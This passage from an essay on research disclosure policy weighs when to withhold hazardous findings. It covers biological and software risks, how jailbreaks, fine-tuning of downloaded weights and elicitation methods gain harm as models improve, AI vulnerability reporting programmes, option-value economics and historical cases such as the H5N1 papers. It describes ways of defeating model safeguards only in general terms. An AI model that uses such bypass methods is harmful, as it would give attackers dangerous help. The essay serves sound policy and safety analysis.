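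The part they withheld has since become easier to recreate. In 2022, repeating the work took people who understood both chemistry and machine learning. AI models that write and explain code have made the machine learning expertise much easier to get, and the computing was never expensive. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that, in biology, a fairly small model trained on specialised data can design toxins, or viruses that infect bacteria. A capable team could probably produce its own list of candidate poisons today without seeing the original.

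Most people still couldn't make the molecules, and nobody has shown publicly that AI has removed the practical obstacles. Keeping the list secret protects less than it did in 2022, because more people can now recreate it. It matters more now to withhold a working method for making one of the molecules, since that is what those people lack. A laboratory reviewing an old decision to withhold a finding should ask which parts are still hard to recreate, and withhold those longest.

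OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also strengthened the precautions on their hosted AI models in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that the models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Those precautions don't protect against a model that someone has downloaded and altered.

### Do defences get cheaper too?

Anyone who argues that falling costs make a finding more dangerous has to explain why lower costs don't help defenders just as much. Defenders can use cheaper models to find and fix software flaws, and cheaper biotechnology to produce vaccines.

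In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model ground invasions and cyberattacks. In these models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In a simplified version of the software case, a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10*p*(1 − *p*). When both sides search a little and *p* is 0.1, that number is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 when *p* is 0.5, then falls to 0.9 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.99, because the defender has found nearly everything. A finding that makes searching easier for both sides is therefore harmful at first and protective later, which is a reason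 to withhold it from the public while defenders catch up.

The result depends on both sides investing. If attackers reach 0.9 while defenders stay at 0.5, attackers have 4.5 usable flaws. The result also depends on the supply of flaws running out. A company can fix every known flaw in a program, but no one has a complete list of the ways to harm a human body.

Defences also need complementary inputs. AI could halve the time it takes to design a vaccine, but this would change little if clinical trials, factories and delivery take most of the time. A malicious group can skip the trials and start as soon as it has what it needs, while a defence may have to reach millions of people before it protects them. So falling costs will probably help attackers sooner in biology than in software, where a patch can reach every user within weeks.

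Governments have begun to spend more on the slow parts of defence. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, the lab will use AI to speed up research on vaccines and medicines, and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help against natural outbreaks too. Some of this could eventually reverse the trend in the worked example, but a laboratory deciding how long to withhold a finding shouldn't count on unfinished defences.

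### When a misuse hazard fades

A finding can stop being dangerous even as it becomes cheap to use. In 2019, people worried that GPT-2 would be used to mass-produce false news. Anyone can now reproduce it for less than the price of a good pair of shoes, but keeping it secret would prevent nothing because far better models are free to download. The danger from machine-written text may well have grown, but GPT-2 no longer adds to it.

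A misuse-enabling result can become obsolete, as a training insight can, but only if the people likely to misuse it have access to the replacement. A better method that only a few careful laboratories have doesn't make the old one safe to publish.

The hazard also fades if its target disappears, as when the last users of a vulnerable program replace it, or if a defence spreads widely enough to make the finding useless. Tighter control of a scarce input can have the same effect, but governments can repeal rules and suppliers can stop checking orders. A laboratory that relies on screening therefore needs it to last as long as the finding would still work.

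## Which findings about models become more harmful as models improve?

Some findings become more dangerous because AI models get better. A method for getting round a model's safeguards does little harm if the model can't do anything dangerous. If the same method works on a model released three years later, it could give someone expert help with a cyberattack.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a method for defeating them, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Elicitation methods get more ability out of a model whether or not it has safeguards.

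### How the harm grows

The expected harm from a published method, when someone tries it on a future model, is roughly

(chance that the method still works) × (harm that the model could then do).

As an invented example, suppose the second term is 1 for today's model and triples with each generation. One method exploits a weakness that the developer can fix, so it has a 20 per cent chance of surviving each new generation. Another exploits a structural weakness, one that comes from how developers build such models, and has an 80 per cent chance.

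| Generations from now | Harm the model could do | Expected harm, fixable weakness | Expected harm, structural weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.22 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.13 | 33.2 |

The two methods look equally harmful when discovered. After four generations of models, the second has only a 41 per cent chance of still working, but its expected harm has grown 33-fold. Expected harm grows when a method's chance of surviving a generation, multiplied by the growth in the harm it can do if it survives, is more than 1. If that harm triples each generation, expected harm grows as long as the chance of survival is above one third.

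Researchers often can't tell whether a weakness they have found is fixable or structural. If they are 90 per cent sure that it is fixable, the expected harm falls to about 0.8 after one generation, then rises to 3.4 after four, because the small chance that it is structural comes to account for most of the expected harm. Testing the method on each new model makes it much easier to tell which kind of weakness it is. If the method still works after two generations, the chance that the weakness is structural rises from 10 per cent to 64 per cent.

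### Harm compared with what?

The harm in the formula should include only what an attacker gains over the alternatives. A dispute in June 2026 showed how much people can disagree about that gain. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic turned the model off for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials believed they knew of a way around the safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a way to make Fable write code demonstrating software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings, said they involved defensive work and not mass exploitation.

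Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In an example from the draft, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak that got a model to find a software flaw would have helped attackers a great deal before the flaw became public. The same jailbreak would add nothing now, because ordinary scanners and other models can find the flaw too.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own draft framework for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on the ability an attacker gains, the range of tasks affected, how easy the method is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most. It measures what an attacker gains over tools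 already available, so the baseline rises as models improve. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

A rating can therefore become too high or too low as models improve. Help with a particular attack becomes less serious once free tools can do the same, but a method that unlocks whatever the model knows may become more serious with a better model. If free models without effective safeguards always trail by one generation, the harm a jailbreak adds in the example is two thirds of each figure in the table and grows at the same rate. If they catch up completely, the jailbreak adds no harm. A laboratory that withholds a method because of its rating should rate it again on each major new model.

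### Can developers fix the weakness?

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that some companies turn away reports of AI weaknesses because they doubt the weaknesses can be fixed. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Anthropic likewise says that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them narrow or very expensive to produce.

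Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class. Both find such weaknesses professionally, so they have some interest in developers taking reports seriously, but other evidence supports them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change its products, enforcement and filters. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two other flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Those two partly involved conventional software flaws, so they are weaker evidence of how fast a developer can repair a safeguard.

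Both sides can be right, because a developer can block a particular jailbreak without removing the tendency that made it possible. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports AISI's finding that safeguards had improved but every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Old techniques evidently keep some of their value, although two of the models resisted them.

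A paper that reports a single jailbreak therefore probably resembles the fixable case. A paper that explains how to produce new jailbreaks whenever a developer blocks the old ones is closer to the structural case, and researchers should be much slower to publish it.

### Why released weights can't be repaired

A company can repair a model that it hosts, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch, and people who want to do harm have the least reason to. They can also weaken the safer version's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data.

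A method that works on a released model will thus keep working as long as anyone has a copy. The harm is limited mainly by the model's ability, which newer models soon exceed. But developers also release the weights of new models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports CAISI's finding that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best closed models at hacking. If a structural weakness affects each new open model, attackers will keep gaining abilities that were recently at the frontier, and developers won't be able to revoke them.

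Telling the developer of an open model about a weakness can still be worthwhile. It can't protect the copies people already have, but it might improve the next release.

### Methods for getting more out of a model

Elicitation can make even an old model more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it write out its reasoning. The paper compares these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a technique as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

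In one technique, a model proposes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second, specially trained model chooses the best. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that lacked it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the second model took about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. That would be a serious expense for a company with millions of customers, but a small one for somebody who needs a single answer.

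Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 1 per cent would be $500,000. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a fivefold gain equals about 19 months of progress. A small team with a free model could get that gain immediately, at least on the tasks where the technique helps.

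Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any one of these estimates. The gains varied greatly by task. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on instruction-following tests as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but did not raise its scores on many other tests.

For an embargo, the most important observation by Davidson and colleagues is that many of the techniques worked only on sufficiently large models. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, generally helped bigger models more. A researcher who tried such a technique on a small model might publish it as a curiosity, and someone else might later find that it makes a large model dangerous. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by adopting protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider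 hazardous.

The 2023 figures don't describe current models. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and web browsing into their products, so adding those techniques again would gain much less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still raised the concern about small teams in 2026, but as a possibility they hadn't measured.

The commercial reason to keep an elicitation method secret fades as rivals discover it, but the misuse reason can grow stronger with each new model that anyone can download. Developers usually don't want to stop the method from working, because it improves their products, so it may be more likely than a jailbreak to work on the next generation of models. It stops adding to what models can do only when developers build it into the models themselves, which are then dangerous without it.

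When its rivals catch up, a laboratory with such a method should test what the method adds to the best open model before deciding whether to publish, and it should expect the next open model to be stronger. It should still share the method with safety testers, who could otherwise underestimate what attackers will be able to do with a model.

### Publish early or wait?

Security researchers have long argued for publishing flaws. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and that other designers can't avoid a mistake they have never heard of. They accept that secrecy can slow an attacker down but object to relying on it as the main protection. They report that the field generally prefers to tell the developer privately first and publish after a delay.

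The example supports dealing with a fixable weakness before models become more capable. Publishing at once leads to a total expected harm of about 2.3 over the five generations in the table. If nobody tells the developer, the weakness is never fixed. If attackers then have a one-in-ten chance of finding it three generations from now, the expected harm in that generation alone is 2.7. A private report would be better than publishing or staying silent, if the developer acts on it, because attackers would learn nothing before the fix.

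Immediate publication of a structural weakness leads to a total of about 56 and may not produce a fix. Without a fix, the benefit would have to come from other effects, such as users no longer trusting a safeguard that doesn't work or regulators requiring other protections. But users and regulators mostly need to know that the safeguard fails, and an independent tester can confirm that without publishing the method.

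Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and they consider it unsafe to post powerful jailbreaks openly before developers have patched them. The case for delaying publication is strongest when a method is general, is hard to fix and works on models that people can download. It is weak when attackers already use the method, because secrecy then mainly keeps users and regulators uninformed.

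### Reporting a flaw to one developer

Researchers can report a flaw privately only if someone will receive the report. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports about them, compared with nine of the ten that mentioned attempts to copy a model. The sample is small, but these companies were more willing to accept reports about threats to their intellectual property than about ways to misuse their products.

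OpenAI's public programme for safety flaws, launched in March 2026, also excludes jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* explains that, to qualify, a flaw must have clear steps or mitigations that would address it. This rule suits a scheme that pays for repairs, but it excludes structural weaknesses, which may need the longest warning. OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for some of the excluded risks, including biological ones.

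Those private programmes impose strict confidentiality. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's agreement covers all findings, and Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. These terms amount to an embargo with no end date. Fear of misuse could justify such an embargo for a structural weakness, but it is a poor reason to hide that a weakness existed after the developer has fixed it.

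Anthropic adopted more open rules in 2026 for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone may submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. (Its new 30-day deadline, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* describes, applies to flaws that it finds in other people's software.)

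Legal risk discourages some researchers, because testing a safeguard can break the developer's terms of use. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes, introduced a standard promise in January 2026 for its customers to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it. The promise covers only their own systems, so a researcher who tries the same method on another company's model needs that company's permission too.

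A reporting channel is also useless if nobody reads the reports. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account, but it shows why some people publish after a private report fails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI broadly support public reporting programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they warned in September 2025 that sorting the reports could take considerable work and that a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

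### Telling several developers at once

Many models share weaknesses because developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar data. If a researcher tells only one developer about a weakness, the others stay exposed, and people may be able to infer the weakness from the first developer's fix. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel, Percy Liang and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to handle shared flaws. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes it as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them, which would standardise communication across the industry.

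Part of that system now exists as a demonstration. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one submission into a report for every affected developer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more. The tool asks for as few as six pieces of information, and researchers who want to give more detail can provide up to 30. At its launch in July 2026, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations.

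Confidentiality agreements can hinder researchers from reporting a weakness to every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's private programme may tell a third company whose model has the same weakness. They want agreements to allow such reports explicitly, and an independent body to notify all affected developers and the relevant government agencies together, under an embargo long enough for a fix. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an arrangement to share information, but the public can't see how much they use it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the American government's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse is for software flaws that AI discovers.

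Notifying everyone is risky because each additional recipient could leak the method. An embargo that lasts until every developer has a fix will also last as long as the slowest one takes. If the weakness is structural, or is in weights that people have already downloaded, the embargo might never end. A coordinator would need to know what kind of weakness was reported before promising the researcher a publication date.

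## What is it worth to wait when publication cannot be undone?

When a laboratory can't yet tell how dangerous a finding is, the option value of waiting can justify a delay even if publishing now looks worthwhile on average. Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness. Nobody can restore the land once it is developed, but people who preserve it can still develop it later. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value arises when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the decision-maker has a chance to learn more.

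Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because the average leaves out the chance to change course after learning more.

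Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Teaching slides by the economist Zhao give a simple example. An investment costs 84 and will earn either 5 or 15 a year, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, investing today is worth 16 on average. Waiting a year to learn which it will earn, and investing only if it is 15, is worth 30. A company that considered only whether the investment would pay on average would invest too soon. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had made the same criticism of the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs".

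### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a finding now is worth +10 if it is benign and −40 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 15 per cent. On average, publishing now is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5.

The expected value of publishing now is positive, so a laboratory that had to make a final decision today would publish. Waiting reveals whether the finding is benign, but lowers the benefit of a benign finding to 8 because everyone gets it later. The laboratory then publishes only if the finding is benign, so waiting is worth 0.85 × 8 = 6.8.

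If the laboratory waits and learns nothing, its best option is to publish late, which is worth 6.8 − 6 = 0.8, less than publishing at once. The only reason to wait is therefore that the laboratory might learn something that leads it to avoid a harmful publication.

Economists measure the advantage in two ways, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related. Arrow and Fisher compare waiting for information with waiting and learning nothing, and here that makes the information worth 6. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with acting at once, which is the comparison that should matter to the laboratory. By that measure, the chance to wait is worth only 4.3, because the delay itself loses 1.7.

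When the chance of harm is above about 5 per cent, waiting to learn for certain whether publication would cause harm is better than publishing at once. Publishing at once still has a positive expected value up to a 20 per cent chance of harm, so a laboratory that weighs only expected benefit against expected harm will publish between those two figures when it should have waited.

Waiting may not produce an answer, though. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule, which is to act only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of the information from waiting. Here the loss is 1.7. If the answer arrives with probability *i*, the expected value of the information is 6*i*, so waiting is better when *i* is above about 0.28.

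Someone else may also publish first. The world then gets the late benefit and the full risk of harm, worth 0.8 together, whatever the laboratory has learned. If this happens with probability *q*, and the answer is otherwise certain, waiting wins while *q* is below about 0.72. When both risks are present and independent, the condition becomes

6 × *i* × (1 − *q*) > 1.7.

A plan can pass each test separately and still fail this one, as the last row of the table shows.

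| What the laboratory does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | 2.5 |
| Waits and is certain to learn the answer | 6.8 |
| Waits and learns nothing | 0.8 |
| Waits with a 50% chance of an answer | 3.8 |
| Waits for a certain answer, with a 50% chance that someone else publishes first | 3.8 |
| Waits with a 50% chance of an answer and a 50% chance that someone else publishes first | 2.3 |

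The review may also be wrong. If it classifies benign and harmful findings correctly 90 per cent of the time, waiting for it is worth about 5.5. A review that is right less than about two thirds of the time isn't worth waiting for.

A laboratory that wants to delay publication needs a plan for learning something that could change its decision, and the finding must be likely to stay secret in the meantime. If either condition is not met, the laboratory will usually do better to decide now whether to publish or withhold.

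### What can a laboratory learn by waiting?

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did about the land. A laboratory can answer some questions about AI findings just by waiting, such as whether a jailbreak will still work on the next generation of models. But if the main uncertainty is what strangers will do with a method, the laboratory may learn little until it publishes.

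Expert review can settle many doubts quickly. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes a check of 734 research registrations at the US National Institutes of Health. A first screening flagged about a dozen (1.6 per cent) as possibly dangerous, but a closer look found none that people could readily use to harm the public. If most worrying findings turn out this way, a short delay for review loses little and usually ends in publication.

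However, the reviewers have to know enough to judge the danger. Holtcamp describes a team that altered the mousepox virus so that it killed mice that normally resist it, raising fears that someone could use the technique on smallpox. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information about smallpox that would have helped them.

Sometimes nobody knows what risks to look for during a delay. In 1943, a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used it to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. Galston would probably have learned nothing about that risk by waiting a year, because nothing in the thesis suggested a weapon.

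### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced this choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 had infected few people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012).

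The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and in December the Board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Board had no legal power over the papers (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). The authors and journals agreed anyway, although *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them. In its announcement, NIH said the government was already working on a secure way to do this (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013).

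In January 2012, the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues also stopped experiments of this kind, at first for 60 days and eventually for about a year. The pause made it less likely that another team would produce and publish the same result while the Board was deciding.

The Board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

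The delay had cleared up one important point. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports that, according to the editor of *Science*, Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, only animals given extremely high doses directly into the windpipe. This seems to have clarified experiments that were already finished, so a clearer first draft might have alarmed the Board less.

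The Board also saw unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript by Fouchier and concluded that it would. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Waiting reveals the truth in the worked example, but here it produced better evidence from which a third of the voting members still drew the opposite conclusion to the majority.

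Part of the reason for the change was logistical. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The Board had first recommended redaction as a compromise. When it learned that this wasn't possible, it had to choose between full publication and keeping the details from nearly everyone, including health officials in countries where the virus was circulating.

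*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, about seven months after he submitted it. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time, so the security review added less than seven months.

The sharpest critic was Michael Osterholm, a Board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012), published by the centre Osterholm runs, summarises his leaked letter. He wrote that officials had arranged a "one-sided" meeting which got the government out of a difficult position and postponed the real question until the next manuscript. Fouchier had already told the Board about a further result that wasn't in the paper.

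NIH rejected the charge. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, replied in a letter that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, and that he had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012).

One of Osterholm's complaints was that the Board had heard no independent expert on whether advances in genetic technology would let people with little skill or money repeat the experiments. This complaint matters especially for a hazard that grows over time. Patterson answered that the Board's own members were experts and had discussed at length whether the papers were "immediately and directly enabling". But that question was about the present. The Board's policy was to support open publication unless misuse posed a significant near-term risk, or a risk so great that no benefit could justify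 it. A finding that only a few laboratories can use today, but thousands may be able to use in ten years, could easily be judged to pose no significant near-term risk.

### When several groups hold the same finding

Whether a secret lasts depends partly on how many groups share it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several groups that can each publish without the others' consent, and that each want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. The group most optimistic about the finding then decides for all of them, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

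Let *V* be the true value of publication, which is negative if publishing would do more harm than good. Each of *N* groups estimates *V* with an independent random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly publish 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is about 50 per cent with four groups and 82 per cent with ten. The model assumes that no group is selfish or biased towards publishing.

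The chance that someone else publishes first can remove the value of waiting. In the worked example, waiting for a conclusive answer is worthwhile only while that chance is below 72 per cent. If each other group has a 16 per cent chance of publishing during the wait, waiting is worthwhile with up to seven such groups, but not with eight.

A group can correct for the curse without contacting the others. Its decision to publish matters only if every other group has held back, so it should estimate the finding's value on the assumption that they all judged it too dangerous. This should make it more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if *V* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two groups should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

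AI laboratories should not read too much into their rivals' silence. A company with a training insight will often keep quiet to protect its lead, whether or not it thinks the insight is dangerous. Silence is better evidence of danger when the finding has little commercial value and others have probably discovered it too.

The groups could also share their reasoning and vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines. But groups with a dangerous secret may not know about one another, and describing the finding to arrange a vote could spread it.

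The curse works in reverse when any one reviewer can block publication. If four reviewers must all approve a paper, and their errors are the same size as before, they will block a paper whose true value is +1 about half the time. A company that requires several approvals, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, will therefore tend to withhold too much even if every reviewer is unbiased. A majority vote, like the one the Board held on the bird flu papers, prevents the most optimistic or most pessimistic member from deciding alone.

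History gives some reason to doubt the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disagreed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so much that the unilateralist's curse partly offset it. Neither side has counted the cases. A leaked government report also differs from a method for causing harm, because the public can use the report to hold officials to account but mostly can't use the method to protect itself.

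### Secrecy can do lasting damage too

The worked example gives a withheld finding a value of zero, which assumes that no harm occurs while it stays secret. But attackers may already know it, and defenders who don't know it can't prepare. Suppose waiting carries some chance of an attack that publication would have prevented, and that this attack would cause the same loss of 40. Once that chance reaches about 11 per cent, waiting is no better than publishing at once. The earlier model of release dates treated lost time for defenders as a steady monthly loss, but a single successful attack can be as irreversible as publication.

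In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish a study of how terrorists could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. The study was meant to show how to protect the supply, but the health department asked the journal not to publish it. According to Holtcamp, the journal went ahead, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer. This argument is strongest if dairies could act on the warning before an attacker could exploit it. If the government could have warned every dairy privately, publication added much less protection.

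Secrecy can also damage trust, and releasing the findings later may not restore it. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks share virus samples through the World Health Organization, and the two ferret teams had received theirs through its network. The Board's majority feared that these countries might cooperate less in future if the United States appeared to be keeping useful results from them. Less cooperation could delay the detection of a pandemic, which would do far more harm than delaying a paper.

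The Board also lost some credibility. In *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), a retired judge who served on the Board recalls that the closed review led to leaks, mistaken reports and criticism from people who often hadn't read the manuscripts. Members couldn't correct the mistakes because they had promised confidentiality. She thought officials should have looked for the danger when they funded the research, long before there was a paper to withhold.

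Information may also stay secret after the reason for secrecy has gone. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy had let a small group of officials make policy without proper public scrutiny, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues present this as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, since one magazine overrode a choice that four governments had made, but they say it may be too soon to judge whether it was a mistake. The staff's complaint is serious, but publishing the design may have been the wrong remedy, because the public can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb.

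These cases show that secrecy can do lasting harm, but not how often it does. Secrets probably last too long partly because an official who releases one may be blamed if someone misuses it, while few people notice when one is kept a year too long. A laboratory can develop the same habit. In the worked example, if the wait ends without an answer, publishing is still worth 0.8 and continued silence is worth nothing. A laboratory that would stay silent in that case needs a 37 per cent chance of getting an answer for waiting to be worthwhile, compared with 28 per cent for one that would publish.

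## What do disclosure deadlines in computer security show?

Computer security researchers have a standard way to limit how long a software flaw stays secret: they report it privately to whoever can fix it and set a date on which they will publish the details, even if it hasn't been fixed. Their records of how often two people find the same flaw also give some idea of how long a secret can last.

### From private report to publication

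Security researchers call this process coordinated disclosure. It begins when a researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or open-source project responsible for the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a patch. After users have had time to install it, the researcher publishes the technical details, which help defenders check the fix and other programmers avoid the same mistake.

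Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If a fix reaches users in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it (Google Project Zero, 2019; last updated July 2025). A vendor that commits to finishing within 14 days after the deadline can get an extension, but the extra days are subtracted from those 30. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it.

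| When users can get the fix | When Project Zero publishes the details | Time to install the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | 30 days |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Day 100, with an extension | Day 120 | 20 days |
| No fix in prospect | Day 90 | None |

In July 2025, the team also began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of making it. An early entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows only that Microsoft received a report about Windows on 17 July and that the deadline would expire on 15 October. Willis (2025), a member of the team, explains that patches are often delayed as they pass from one company to another. For example, a chip maker may have finished a patch that the firms using its chip have yet to pass on to users. Those firms learn from the announcement that a patch should be coming. The trial also covers flaws found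 by Big Sleep, an AI system that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind.

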